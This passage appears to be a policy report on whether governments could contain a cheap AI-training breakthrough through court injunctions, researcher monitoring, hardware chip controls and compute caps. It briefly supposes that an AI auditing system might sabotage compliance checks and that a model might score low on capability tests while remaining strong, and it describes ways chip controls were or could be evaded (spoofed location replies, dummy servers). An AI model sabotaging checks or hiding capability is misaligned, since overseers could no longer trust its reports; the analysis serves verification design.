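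The government's case would be stronger than it was in 1979 on one point. A reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium and a weapons industry, while a reader of this paper might need only 32 rented chips and $140,000. A judge could grant a longer injunction if the company had already trained a dangerous model and government testers could show the judge what the model did. Without that evidence or a new law, the government would probably lose.

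Even if granted, an injunction would bind only the company, its employees, and others who knew of the order and were working with them. A former colleague in Toronto who already had the code could still post it, and the American court could then no longer protect it as a secret.

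## Could states monitor the people able to use the idea?

A court can stop one company from publishing, but other people may already understand the method or be close to finding it. To keep the method from spreading, a government would have to identify those people, find out what they were doing, and persuade or force them not to use what they knew. That might work with a few thousand specialists but would be close to hopeless with millions of people.

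### How many people know enough?

A rough count comes from the notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its four drafters, who include Barnett, all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could well cause human extinction.

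| Group | Rough size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People essential to building leading models | Hundreds | The head of an Amazon AI laboratory would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models add up to 2,708, and some companies publish no list |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
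| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Company staff numbers |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million people use the model-sharing site Hugging Face |

The drafters think thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. Scher estimates tens of thousands in his later paper on verifying research bans.

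These estimates are for compute-heavy AI. A 32-chip run would need less of the specialists' skill, and far more people can repeat a method than could have invented it. If the inventor published a simple method with working code, the group states would need to monitor would shift from the second row of the table towards the last.

Suppose one person in 10,000 would defy a ban. That would be three people among 30,000 specialists, but 1,000 among 10 million. Monitoring the larger group would also take proportionally more staff. An interviewer who saw three people a day could see about 660 in a year, so annual interviews would require about 45 interviewers for 30,000 people and about 15,000 for 10 million.

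An unpublished method would be much easier to contain. Perhaps a few dozen employees would know it, and a government could keep in touch with all of them.

### What a ban would forbid

The draft treaty would restrict improvements in training that make general-purpose AI much more capable or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop it. This would include a breakthrough that made powerful AI cheap to train. The restrictions could also extend beyond today's neural networks to approaches such as brain-inspired AI. Governments would allow some sensitive research under supervision and prohibit the rest, and no member could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

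Each member would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for people to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. This would be valuable here because someone working on a permitted problem might stumble on a much cheaper way to train AI. The channel would work only if people could use it without fear of prosecution.

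Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would fail if an approach needing far less compute succeeded. They also accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might pursue such an approach without foreign intelligence services noticing. Their research ban would therefore mainly help prevent the discovery, and would do much less once the method was public.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

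Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify such a ban and sorts them by what they target. The last column of this table applies his list to a method that needs only 32 chips, a case he does not analyse.

| Target | Measures | Examples | Value if training needs 32 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Still useful, though a small project has few insiders |
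| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, review of papers before publication | Useful while only known laboratories have the method |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what users ask models to do | Misses small clusters that nobody declared |
| Spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Keeping AI that can do research out of circulation, protecting algorithms and data | Little use after publication |

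He designed the list with three kinds of violator in mind. A state might run a secret programme with excellent security and hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would be highly skilled but generally law-abiding. Rogue academics would have few resources and perhaps an ideological motive, and he expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new paradigm. A published method that needs little compute would give them that new paradigm.

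### Informants, interviews and spies

Scher proposes rewards for informants. The draft treaty would void any employment contract that stopped people from reporting violations, and it would protect informants, their relatives and their close associates.

Informants have exposed programmes that other methods missed. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons while building a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions for years, but their firmest evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

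A programme of that size has many insiders who might report it, while a project that trains powerful AI on 32 chips might have five members. If each insider had a 5% chance of reporting their project in any year, a project with 100 staff would have a 99% chance of exposure within a year. A project with five would have a 23% chance within a year, and about a 6% chance during a 90-day training run.

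Inspectors would interview researchers about what they had worked on since the ban began. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could observe to prevent misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility.

Iraq shows how a government can frustrate that right. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to question Iraqis without officials present. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, reported the following March that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews. Ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the week before his report. The draft treaty allows the researcher's own government to have an observer present, which would make candid answers about that government's secrets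 even less likely.

Scher would add lie detectors as a weak extra signal. In a 2003 example from the US National Research Council, a polygraph test strict enough to catch eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees would also fail about 1,600 innocent people.

A treaty can also protect ordinary intelligence work. Arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring satellites, and the draft treaty has a similar rule. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because there are so few of them. That would help expose a state programme built around famous scientists, but five unknown graduates could disappear without attracting attention.

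Searches could confirm a suspicion, since researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power. The draft treaty would give a host 24 hours to admit inspectors. An inspection would also need consensus on a council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

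### Checks inside laboratories

Scher prefers automated checks for organisations that admit to doing sensitive work. An AI system would read all the code, experiment logs and research documents and tell inspectors only about possible violations, such as a new training algorithm, so they would not see the organisation's other secrets. Inspectors would still need to be sure that the system had seen everything, including code written on a private laptop. They would also need to trust the system, but a clever programmer might deceive it, and it might be unreliable or sabotage the checks.

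Inspectors could also examine the code for training runs on monitored clusters and reject any run that used an unfamiliar method. Scher reasons that a covert team might test its ideas on a few hidden chips but would need a large cluster to turn them into a powerful model, and that inspectors would discover the new method when the team asked to use that cluster.

This check would fail if a breakthrough let the team finish the job on its hidden chips. It would still limit the damage by stopping the owners of the largest clusters from using the method at full scale, where it might produce far more powerful systems. It is therefore probably the most valuable laboratory check after a breakthrough, provided governments could enforce it on their own companies and on rivals.

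### Would people obey a ban?

Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, because most people obey the law, investors would withdraw, and the work would become stigmatized. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the authorities will enforce the ban.

If the guess is right, a ban could greatly delay rediscovery of an unpublished method. Suppose rivals would otherwise take three years on average, and that this time is inversely proportional to research effort. Cutting effort to 10% would then extend the average to 30 years, and cutting it to 1% would extend it to 300. But the remaining researchers would include people in secret state programmes and the most determined private ones, so they might accomplish far more than a random sample of the same size.

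### Paying scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists faced unemployment, and American officials feared that hostile governments would hire them. The United States began paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme. In 1992 it agreed with Russia, Japan and the European Community to found the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and funded civilian research by former weapons scientists. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) explains that the scientists could not be made to forget what they knew, so the aim was to remove their financial reason to sell it.

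There is some evidence that it worked. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists and published the results in *International Security* in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. But the survey recorded only what scientists said they would consider, and those with grants may have differed from the rest in other ways.

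The money also reached many of the wrong people. A 2007 US Government Accountability Office review of 97 projects in a related Energy Department programme found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists paid had claimed no weapons experience. Even a few defectors may be enough to spread weapons knowledge. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert had probably helped Iran with explosives technology between about 1996 and 2002. According to a member state, he had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme.

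Companies compete to hire AI researchers at high salaries, so a modest grant would not persuade one to give up a valuable discovery, as it might have persuaded an unpaid Soviet physicist. A grant might be enough after a research ban, which would put many AI researchers out of work, and Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow centre as a model for supporting researchers and keeping track of their jobs. If only 50 people knew a method, a government could offer each of them $5 million a year, or $250 million a year in total, but it could not buy the silence of everyone who had downloaded a paper describing the method.

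### Killing scientists

Israel has tried to destroy Iran's nuclear expertise by killing the people who have it. According to Agahi, at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists reportedly died in the attacks of June 2025. In a second campaign, which the United States and Israel began in late February 2026, Israel also appears to have targeted junior researchers. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) quotes an Israeli security source who said the targets included "the ranks that could replace them", as well as libraries and archives.

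The killings probably slowed the work. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, said in Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market* that Iran would find new managers and scientists but could not easily replace the experience of the dead, and that fear might discourage their successors. Yet in April 2026 Nicole Grajewski, a specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that Iran could theoretically build a weapon within one to two years if the war stopped. It still had its uranium stockpile and years of accumulated knowledge.

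Assassination can also backfire. After Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, was assassinated in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law to raise uranium enrichment to 20% and reduce international monitoring unless sanctions eased. Agahi cites this as evidence that an assassination can lead a state to expand its programme. But Iran also objected to the sanctions, so the killing may not have been the main cause of the law.

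Nobody can say how much delay the deaths caused, because the attacks also destroyed laboratories and enrichment plants. A state that killed the inventors of a cheap training method would gain even less, because their successors would not have to rebuild a factory and a colleague who feared being next could publish the code in minutes. Killing civilian researchers in peacetime would also be murder, and other governments could treat it as an act of war.

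### Limits already in force

The United States already restricts what some people may do with their expertise. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred "US persons" from helping certain Chinese factories develop or produce advanced chips without a licence. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and everyone inside the United States. The rule applies even to work that involves no American equipment. ASML promptly told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers withdrew engineers from Chinese plants.

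A similar rule could forbid US persons to help named foreign laboratories use a training method. It would work best against formal jobs, which leave records such as contracts and salary payments. It would not cover a Chinese researcher who learned the method in California and then went home. Companies in California also can't rely on contracts to stop staff from joining a competitor, because state law voids most such agreements.

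The US government has narrow powers to restrict travel. In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed the State Department to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's operatives. Agee had declared that he would cause harm, so his case gives little support for barring every researcher who knows something valuable from traveling.

China goes much further, requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before they travel abroad, according to a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose these people for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer. By September the government had begun applying the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives,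 even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not comment.

Since 15 September 2026, published rules have allowed Chinese authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on technology exports. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

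Travel limits keep people away from foreign employers and make it harder for foreign spies to meet them, but they don't stop a researcher in Hangzhou from posting a paper. They suit a state that wants to keep a method to itself and already controls its researchers' communications.

### Repression, emigration and chilled research

Governments that gain the power to monitor researchers could also use it against dissidents, and Scher names political repression and excessive surveillance among the risks of the measures he lists. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence might otherwise give one to ten people unrivalled power. They would limit abuse with narrow legal powers, public reporting and joint control by several countries.

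Their reply is weaker if a breakthrough greatly reduces the compute needed for training. If thousands of groups could train powerful systems, the method would be less likely to concentrate power in ten people, although the owners of the largest clusters might still dominate. Governments would also have to monitor many more people, and supervising a profession would become harder to distinguish from mass surveillance.

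Barnett warns that researchers might also move to countries that refuse to cooperate with monitoring. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 after officials accused him of communist ties. The United States kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles. The Straits Times notes that ambitious engineers may similarly go abroad earlier in their careers to avoid China's travel limits.

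A treaty backed by both the United States and China could plausibly leave researchers who need giant clusters with few attractive places to go, because its members could deny visas and chips to countries that sheltered violators. But someone with a cheap training method would need only a country that could offer 32 chips and a salary.

Monitoring discourages lawful work too. The US Justice Department's China Initiative ran from 2018 to 2022 and aimed to stop economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics over undeclared Chinese ties and later dropped several of those cases. A survey of about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, found that 61% had thought about leaving the United States. The respondents weren't a random sample, so the true share may be lower.

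To reduce this harm, the draft treaty exempts applied research and lets scientists ask officials where the boundary lies. Scher also suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, so that nobody breaks the law by accident, and thinks automated review could give answers quickly. He admits that nobody can reliably predict what a line of research will lead to. For example, a project to make medical software cheaper to train could produce the method that officials wanted to prevent.

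### When AI does the research

All these measures assume that people do the research, but Scher thinks AI systems might be doing all of it by the time any such treaty takes effect. Barnett says this would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective. An AI system doesn't need a visa or a salary, and its owner can make as many copies as they like. A small model running on a home computer is also much harder to find than a person.

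According to Scher, one advantage of monitoring AI systems is that it raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Companies already scan what users ask their models to do, for example to catch attempts to make biological weapons, and could also scan for forbidden AI research. But users can disguise their requests, and the scans would cover only chips that inspectors know about.

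A treaty could try to prevent such systems from being built. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and refusing approval to models that score too well on tests of AI research. But evaluators cannot yet determine the most a model can do, so a model might score low enough to be approved and still be good at AI research.

A breakthrough that greatly reduced the compute needed for training could cause this problem immediately, because the first system trained with the new method might itself be able to do AI research. Its owner could then make further improvements without recruiting specialists, so governments would have no hiring to detect and perhaps no colleagues who could become informants. Scher concludes that a covert project needs both experts and compute before AI can do research, but only compute afterwards. Governments would then have to monitor chips,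 even though the method needs very few of them.

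## Could chips already installed be found and controlled?

If governments can't monitor everyone who understands the method, they could try to control the chips that would run it. About 31 million H100-equivalents had been delivered or were on their way by mid-2026, and their makers didn't design them for inspection. A few companies own most of that computing power, so governments could probably bring most of it under supervision within a few years. That would be enough if a dangerous system needed 32,000 chips, but not if it needed 32, because the small share left unsupervised could be enough to run it.

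### What can be added to a chip in use

Hardware-enabled controls are functions in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it) or its server that report or restrict where and how the chip is used. Some need special circuits, which have to be designed into new chips. Others need only a software update if the chip already holds a secret key to prove its identity, as Nvidia's recent data-centre chips do. Governments can also put physical barriers, cameras or inspectors around chips of any age.

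*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 paper by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as a product or working prototype. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no new research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Ansari based the ratings on his reading of published work, not on tests.

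| Mechanism | Can it be added to chips in use? | Who must cooperate | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Yes, by software on recent data-centre chips | Owner and chipmaker | Near-term; a tamper-resistant version requires R&D |
| Remote attestation | Only if the chip already holds a key | Owner and chipmaker | Near-term for commercial versions; requires R&D to resist hostile states |
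| Licences that expire | Strong versions only in new chips | Chipmaker and licence issuer | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links between chips | Yes, in a data centre's cabling; no, inside the chip | Owner, or chipmaker | Near-term in the cabling; speculative in the chip |
| Secure enclosures | Probably | Owner | Requires R&D |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Owner and host government | Currently deployable |
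| Powering down | Yes | Owner, or a government able to compel the owner | Not rated |

Most of the other mechanisms that Ansari rates as deployable are tools for cloud companies and customs officers, such as billing records, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, export controls and refusing service to a customer. He rates customer identity checks and a chip registry as near-term. Counting FLOP on the chip and proving cryptographically how someone trained a model require R&D, and a system in which several governments must jointly approve each run is speculative. He concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

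### Location by signal delay

A delay-based location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. If the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow the area. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A fast reply to a nearby server would show that the chip hasn't been moved far away.

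A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a chip's owner can add delay but can't remove it. Regulators must therefore have landmarks close to every approved site and treat slow or missing replies as a reason to investigate. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test that used 167 landmarks to place one Nvidia chip within 270 kilometres of its declared site and another within 44 kilometres. That is precise enough to tell most countries apart, but not to find a building.

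*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. The system's main weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program runs parts of a chip at the same time and records the order in which they finish, which varies from chip to chip. In a small test on 24 Nvidia H200s, it matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip, and all of them when it took the better of two runs. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which could make it hard to judge a chip's distance from how quickly it replies. A 1% variation in that time, or 29 milliseconds, could hide a move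 of about 2,900 kilometres, because light in optical fibre covers some 200 kilometres per millisecond and the signal must travel both ways. The chips must also be registered beforehand. Tee and Happel would do this before sale, so the millions already sold could be registered only if their owners volunteered them.

### Attestation and licences

Remote attestation lets a chip prove what it is and what firmware it is running. The manufacturer burns a unique key into the chip. Each time the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, then signs a report that a distant computer can compare with the expected values. Cloud customers already use this to check that nobody has tampered with a rented machine.

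A regulator would also want to know what the chip is computing, which is harder to find out. The program would have to run in a sealed-off part of the processor that could confirm which program is running without revealing the owner's secrets. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of Intel's earlier version, and Ansari notes that existing versions for AI chips were not ready for jobs spread across many processors.

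An expiring licence goes further than attestation because it works even if the owner stops cooperating. The chip starts with a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. A regulator periodically sends a signed licence that tops up the allowance, and the chip slows or stops if none arrives. In one design from RAND, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal speed. Another design scatters thousands of tiny licence-checking circuits across the chip, so an attacker would have to defeat them all. Ten thousand of these circuits would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

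Nobody has built and tested either design against a determined attacker. Whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's AI, so Ansari thinks many states would refuse these chips. Some proposals would require a majority of governments to agree before anyone withheld a licence.

### Links, enclosures and inspectors

Training on many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. A government could use that difference to prevent large training runs while still letting the chips answer questions. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could send answers to users but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need access to the building to check the cabling, but they wouldn't need to read any code. Building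 the limit into the chip is more speculative. Better methods of training over slow connections weaken both approaches. Start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

A secure enclosure puts a second processor between the AI chip and everything else. This processor can see the data and instructions going in and out, so it could save samples of the chip's memory for inspectors, limit which other chips it talks to, or block a forbidden program. If someone opens the enclosure, it erases its keys or disables the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. This makes enclosures the most promising of the stronger controls for hardware already in use, but owners would have to let technicians into every server room, and the designers expect early versions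 to compromise on security.

Inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors compare the chips in a building with a list of serial numbers, check a random sample by hand and leave cameras to show whether anyone removes chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site visits as highly effective but invasive and costly. They suggest visiting only in high-risk cases and using delay checks and video tours elsewhere. They also propose asking an owner at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip.

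Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group shipped the real servers and then showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the company's representatives against those submitted in advance, and make sure the machines work.

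Barnett treats powering down as the last resort if states don't trust any of these methods. Owners would switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This works on chips of any age and reveals nothing about what they were used for, but it would end every service that runs on them.

### Washington, Nvidia and Beijing

The United States has come close to requiring location checks on exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).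 Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. An August 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the department a year to do so and required the tracking to be in place before a chip was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. That version would therefore cover future shipments but do little about chips already abroad.

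Companies could comply with the Chip Security Act through signal checks, inspections or sworn statements. The government would learn where a chip is but gain no power to turn it off. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the act requires "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)).

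Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. A program on each server collects read-only data and sends it to Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software works with the H100 generation and the two that followed, but only the newer two support cryptographic attestation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software uses the collected data and signal delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be.

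Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if each is as powerful as three H100s, they make up about 1% of the world's stock. Nvidia will also inspect some chips after delivery, but it hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

Chinese officials regard such features as a threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia about alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which it said would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). In September the agency reportedly told large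 Chinese companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips. Controls imposed by the United States alone could therefore push buyers towards Chinese chips that lack them. A treaty would have to let each side check the other's hardware and examine the checking system.

### Finding the chips

All of these controls except those built in at the factory depend on knowing where the chips are. Barnett's plan to move large clusters into monitored data centres needs a minimum cluster size. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets this threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 32 H100s would have to move, but two separate groups of 16 could stay.

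Inspectors could start from manufacturers' sales records, but these soon become incomplete. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia sells through server builders and a few large distributors, who sell on to many small resellers. Owners also resell old chips. US officials have records of what companies shipped, but these don't show who has the chips now.

Smuggled chips leave even fewer records. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle figure is a small share of world sales, but it is enough for about 4,400 clusters of 32 chips. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the manufacturer TSMC through front companies (CSIS's *The Architecture of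 AI Leadership*). Those went into Huawei's own products, which Nvidia's software doesn't cover.

Governments could hide chips too. Barnett expects some to refuse inspectors access to military data centres, and warns that a state anticipating a ban might stockpile chips. Even an honest state would struggle to prove it had no hidden stock. If the United States declared 99% of the chips on its territory, China would still have to worry about the other 1%.

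Inspecting small owners would be easier than finding them. If the owners outside the five American giants and China kept their almost 5 million H100-equivalents in groups of 32, there would be about 156,000 sites. An inspector who visited two sites a day could cover 440 in a year, so about 355 inspectors could visit every site annually. A large state or an international agency could easily employ that many. But the inspectors would need to know where every site was, and an owner who meant to break the rules would have moved the chips before they arrived.

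### Waiting for old chips to wear out

Governments could instead require controls in every new chip and wait for the old ones to go out of use. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If work started in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. But a breakthrough at a leading company might stay secret for only six months to two years.

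Old chips would remain in use after that. In their 2025 accounts, Alphabet and Microsoft assumed that servers last six years, Meta assumed five and a half, and Amazon had cut its figure for some equipment from six years to five. These are estimates of how long a server will be worth running, and many chips keep working much longer. For example, the 270-kilometre location test in 2026 used a V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017.

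Failure rates give another estimate. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, and attributed roughly 220 of them to faulty GPUs or their memory. If each of those had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year at that rate. The true rate is probably much lower, since a restart or repair often fixes the problem.

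Suppose, generously, that every chip sold since mid-2026 had carried perfect controls. The 31 million H100-equivalents sold earlier would shrink like this:

| What happens to the old chips | H100-equivalents left after six years | Clusters of 32 they could form |
|---|---|---|
| 2% fail each year | 27.5 million | 860,000 |
| 9% fail each year | 17.6 million | 550,000 |
| Owners scrap 99% at six years | 310,000 | 9,700 |

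Replacing old chips with controlled ones works much better against AI that needs a lot of compute. The world's stock of chips has recently been growing 2.6-fold a year, and after four more years at that pace the old chips would make up only about 2% of it. Anyone who needed the largest clusters would then have to use controlled chips, but someone who needed only 32 chips could keep using old ones for many years.

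### Thirty-two chips and one

Controls that rely on scale would not catch a 32-chip run. The chips would fit inside one of the 128-chip groups that a limit on links would allow. A counter on each chip would record about 3 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days, the same as for a chip in a run a thousand times larger. Power monitoring would show four servers. Software that recognises training from power and network use has reached 95% accuracy on cooperative systems, according to Ansari, but no one has tested it properly against people trying to hide their training, and a new training method might produce unfamiliar patterns.

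Tamper-resistant controls would also be less effective if training took only a few chips. Ansari argues that controls don't have to be unbreakable because even a state with a specialised laboratory couldn't afford to attack thousands of chips one at a time. A team that needs only 32 might manage it, so each chip would have to be far more secure than is necessary against a project the size of today's largest.

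Some controls would still work on as few as 32 data-centre chips. A cloud company could check its customers' identities and refuse suspicious ones, although a 32-chip rental looks ordinary. Location checks and a registry would show who holds the chips and where they are, which would help investigators who already had a tip. An expiring licence works the same way on one chip as on 10,000. A secure enclosure that ran only approved programs could go furthest, because it would block a new method even if nobody recognised it, but every university and start-up would need approval for each new training program. Powering down would work on any chip that inspectors could find.

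If the method needed only one H100 for three days, the run could start and finish between two routine location checks without the chip moving. Only licences, enclosures and powering down chips would do much to stop it.

Almost none of these would work on gaming cards. Ordinary shops sell them without registering the buyer. Owners keep them at home, where no cloud company knows who is using them and inspectors need a warrant to enter. Gaming cards also lack the attestation features that make remote checks on data-centre chips practical. One RTX 4090 draws about 450 watts, less than a toaster. If ten million homes had a suitable card, visiting each once a year would take about 23,000 inspectors at the same two visits a day.

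Export law covers some of these cards. The 2023 US rules restricted sales of the RTX 4090 to China, and Nvidia responded by releasing a slower version. Those rules largely exempt weaker cards that aren't meant for data centres, and the Chip Security Act would not apply to cards sold within the United States.

In 2021, because cryptocurrency miners were buying up the supply of gaming cards, Nvidia began selling cards that detected a common kind of mining and halved their own speed. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model. By May 2022, little more than a year after the restriction began, outside programmers had found a way to restore full mining speed, even though Nvidia controlled the hardware and had designed it to recognise one well-known calculation. A government trying to block a secret training method would first have to learn what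 to look for, and then persuade millions of owners to install an update.

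## Would a global cap on compute still work?

A compute cap is a binding limit on how much computing an AI project may do, or on how much AI hardware may exist. A cap that governments agreed on while training powerful AI took a lot of compute would still restrain the largest projects after a breakthrough reduced the compute needed. To restrain small projects too, governments would have to lower the cap until it covered ordinary computers.

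### Three kinds of cap

A cap on run size forbids training any model with more than a set number of FLOP. Developers could own any number of chips, as long as no single run exceeded the limit.

A cap on unmonitored chips limits how many chips an owner may keep together outside supervised sites. It helps enforce the cap on run size, because someone with only a few hidden chips would need years to finish a forbidden run.

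A cap on the world's stock of AI chips works in practice through production quotas. It limits what all developers combined can do, and how fast a state could scale up if it left an agreement.

### The draft treaty's limits

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 uses all three:

| What the treaty limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 FLOP; needs approval above 10^22 |
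| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Chips in one unmonitored cluster | 16 H100-equivalents |
| World production of AI chips | Yearly quota, if the treaty's council wants one |

Developers already exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and better algorithms keep increasing what a training run of a given size can produce. They compare the limit to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the United States and other powers scrap warships to comply. People could still use existing models.

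A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list.

The cluster limit counts memory as well as speed, and covers chips that share a building or a very fast connection. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming a fast, low-precision form of arithmetic. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, the rate used in the earlier estimates of 32-chip runs, they would take 18 days and five years.

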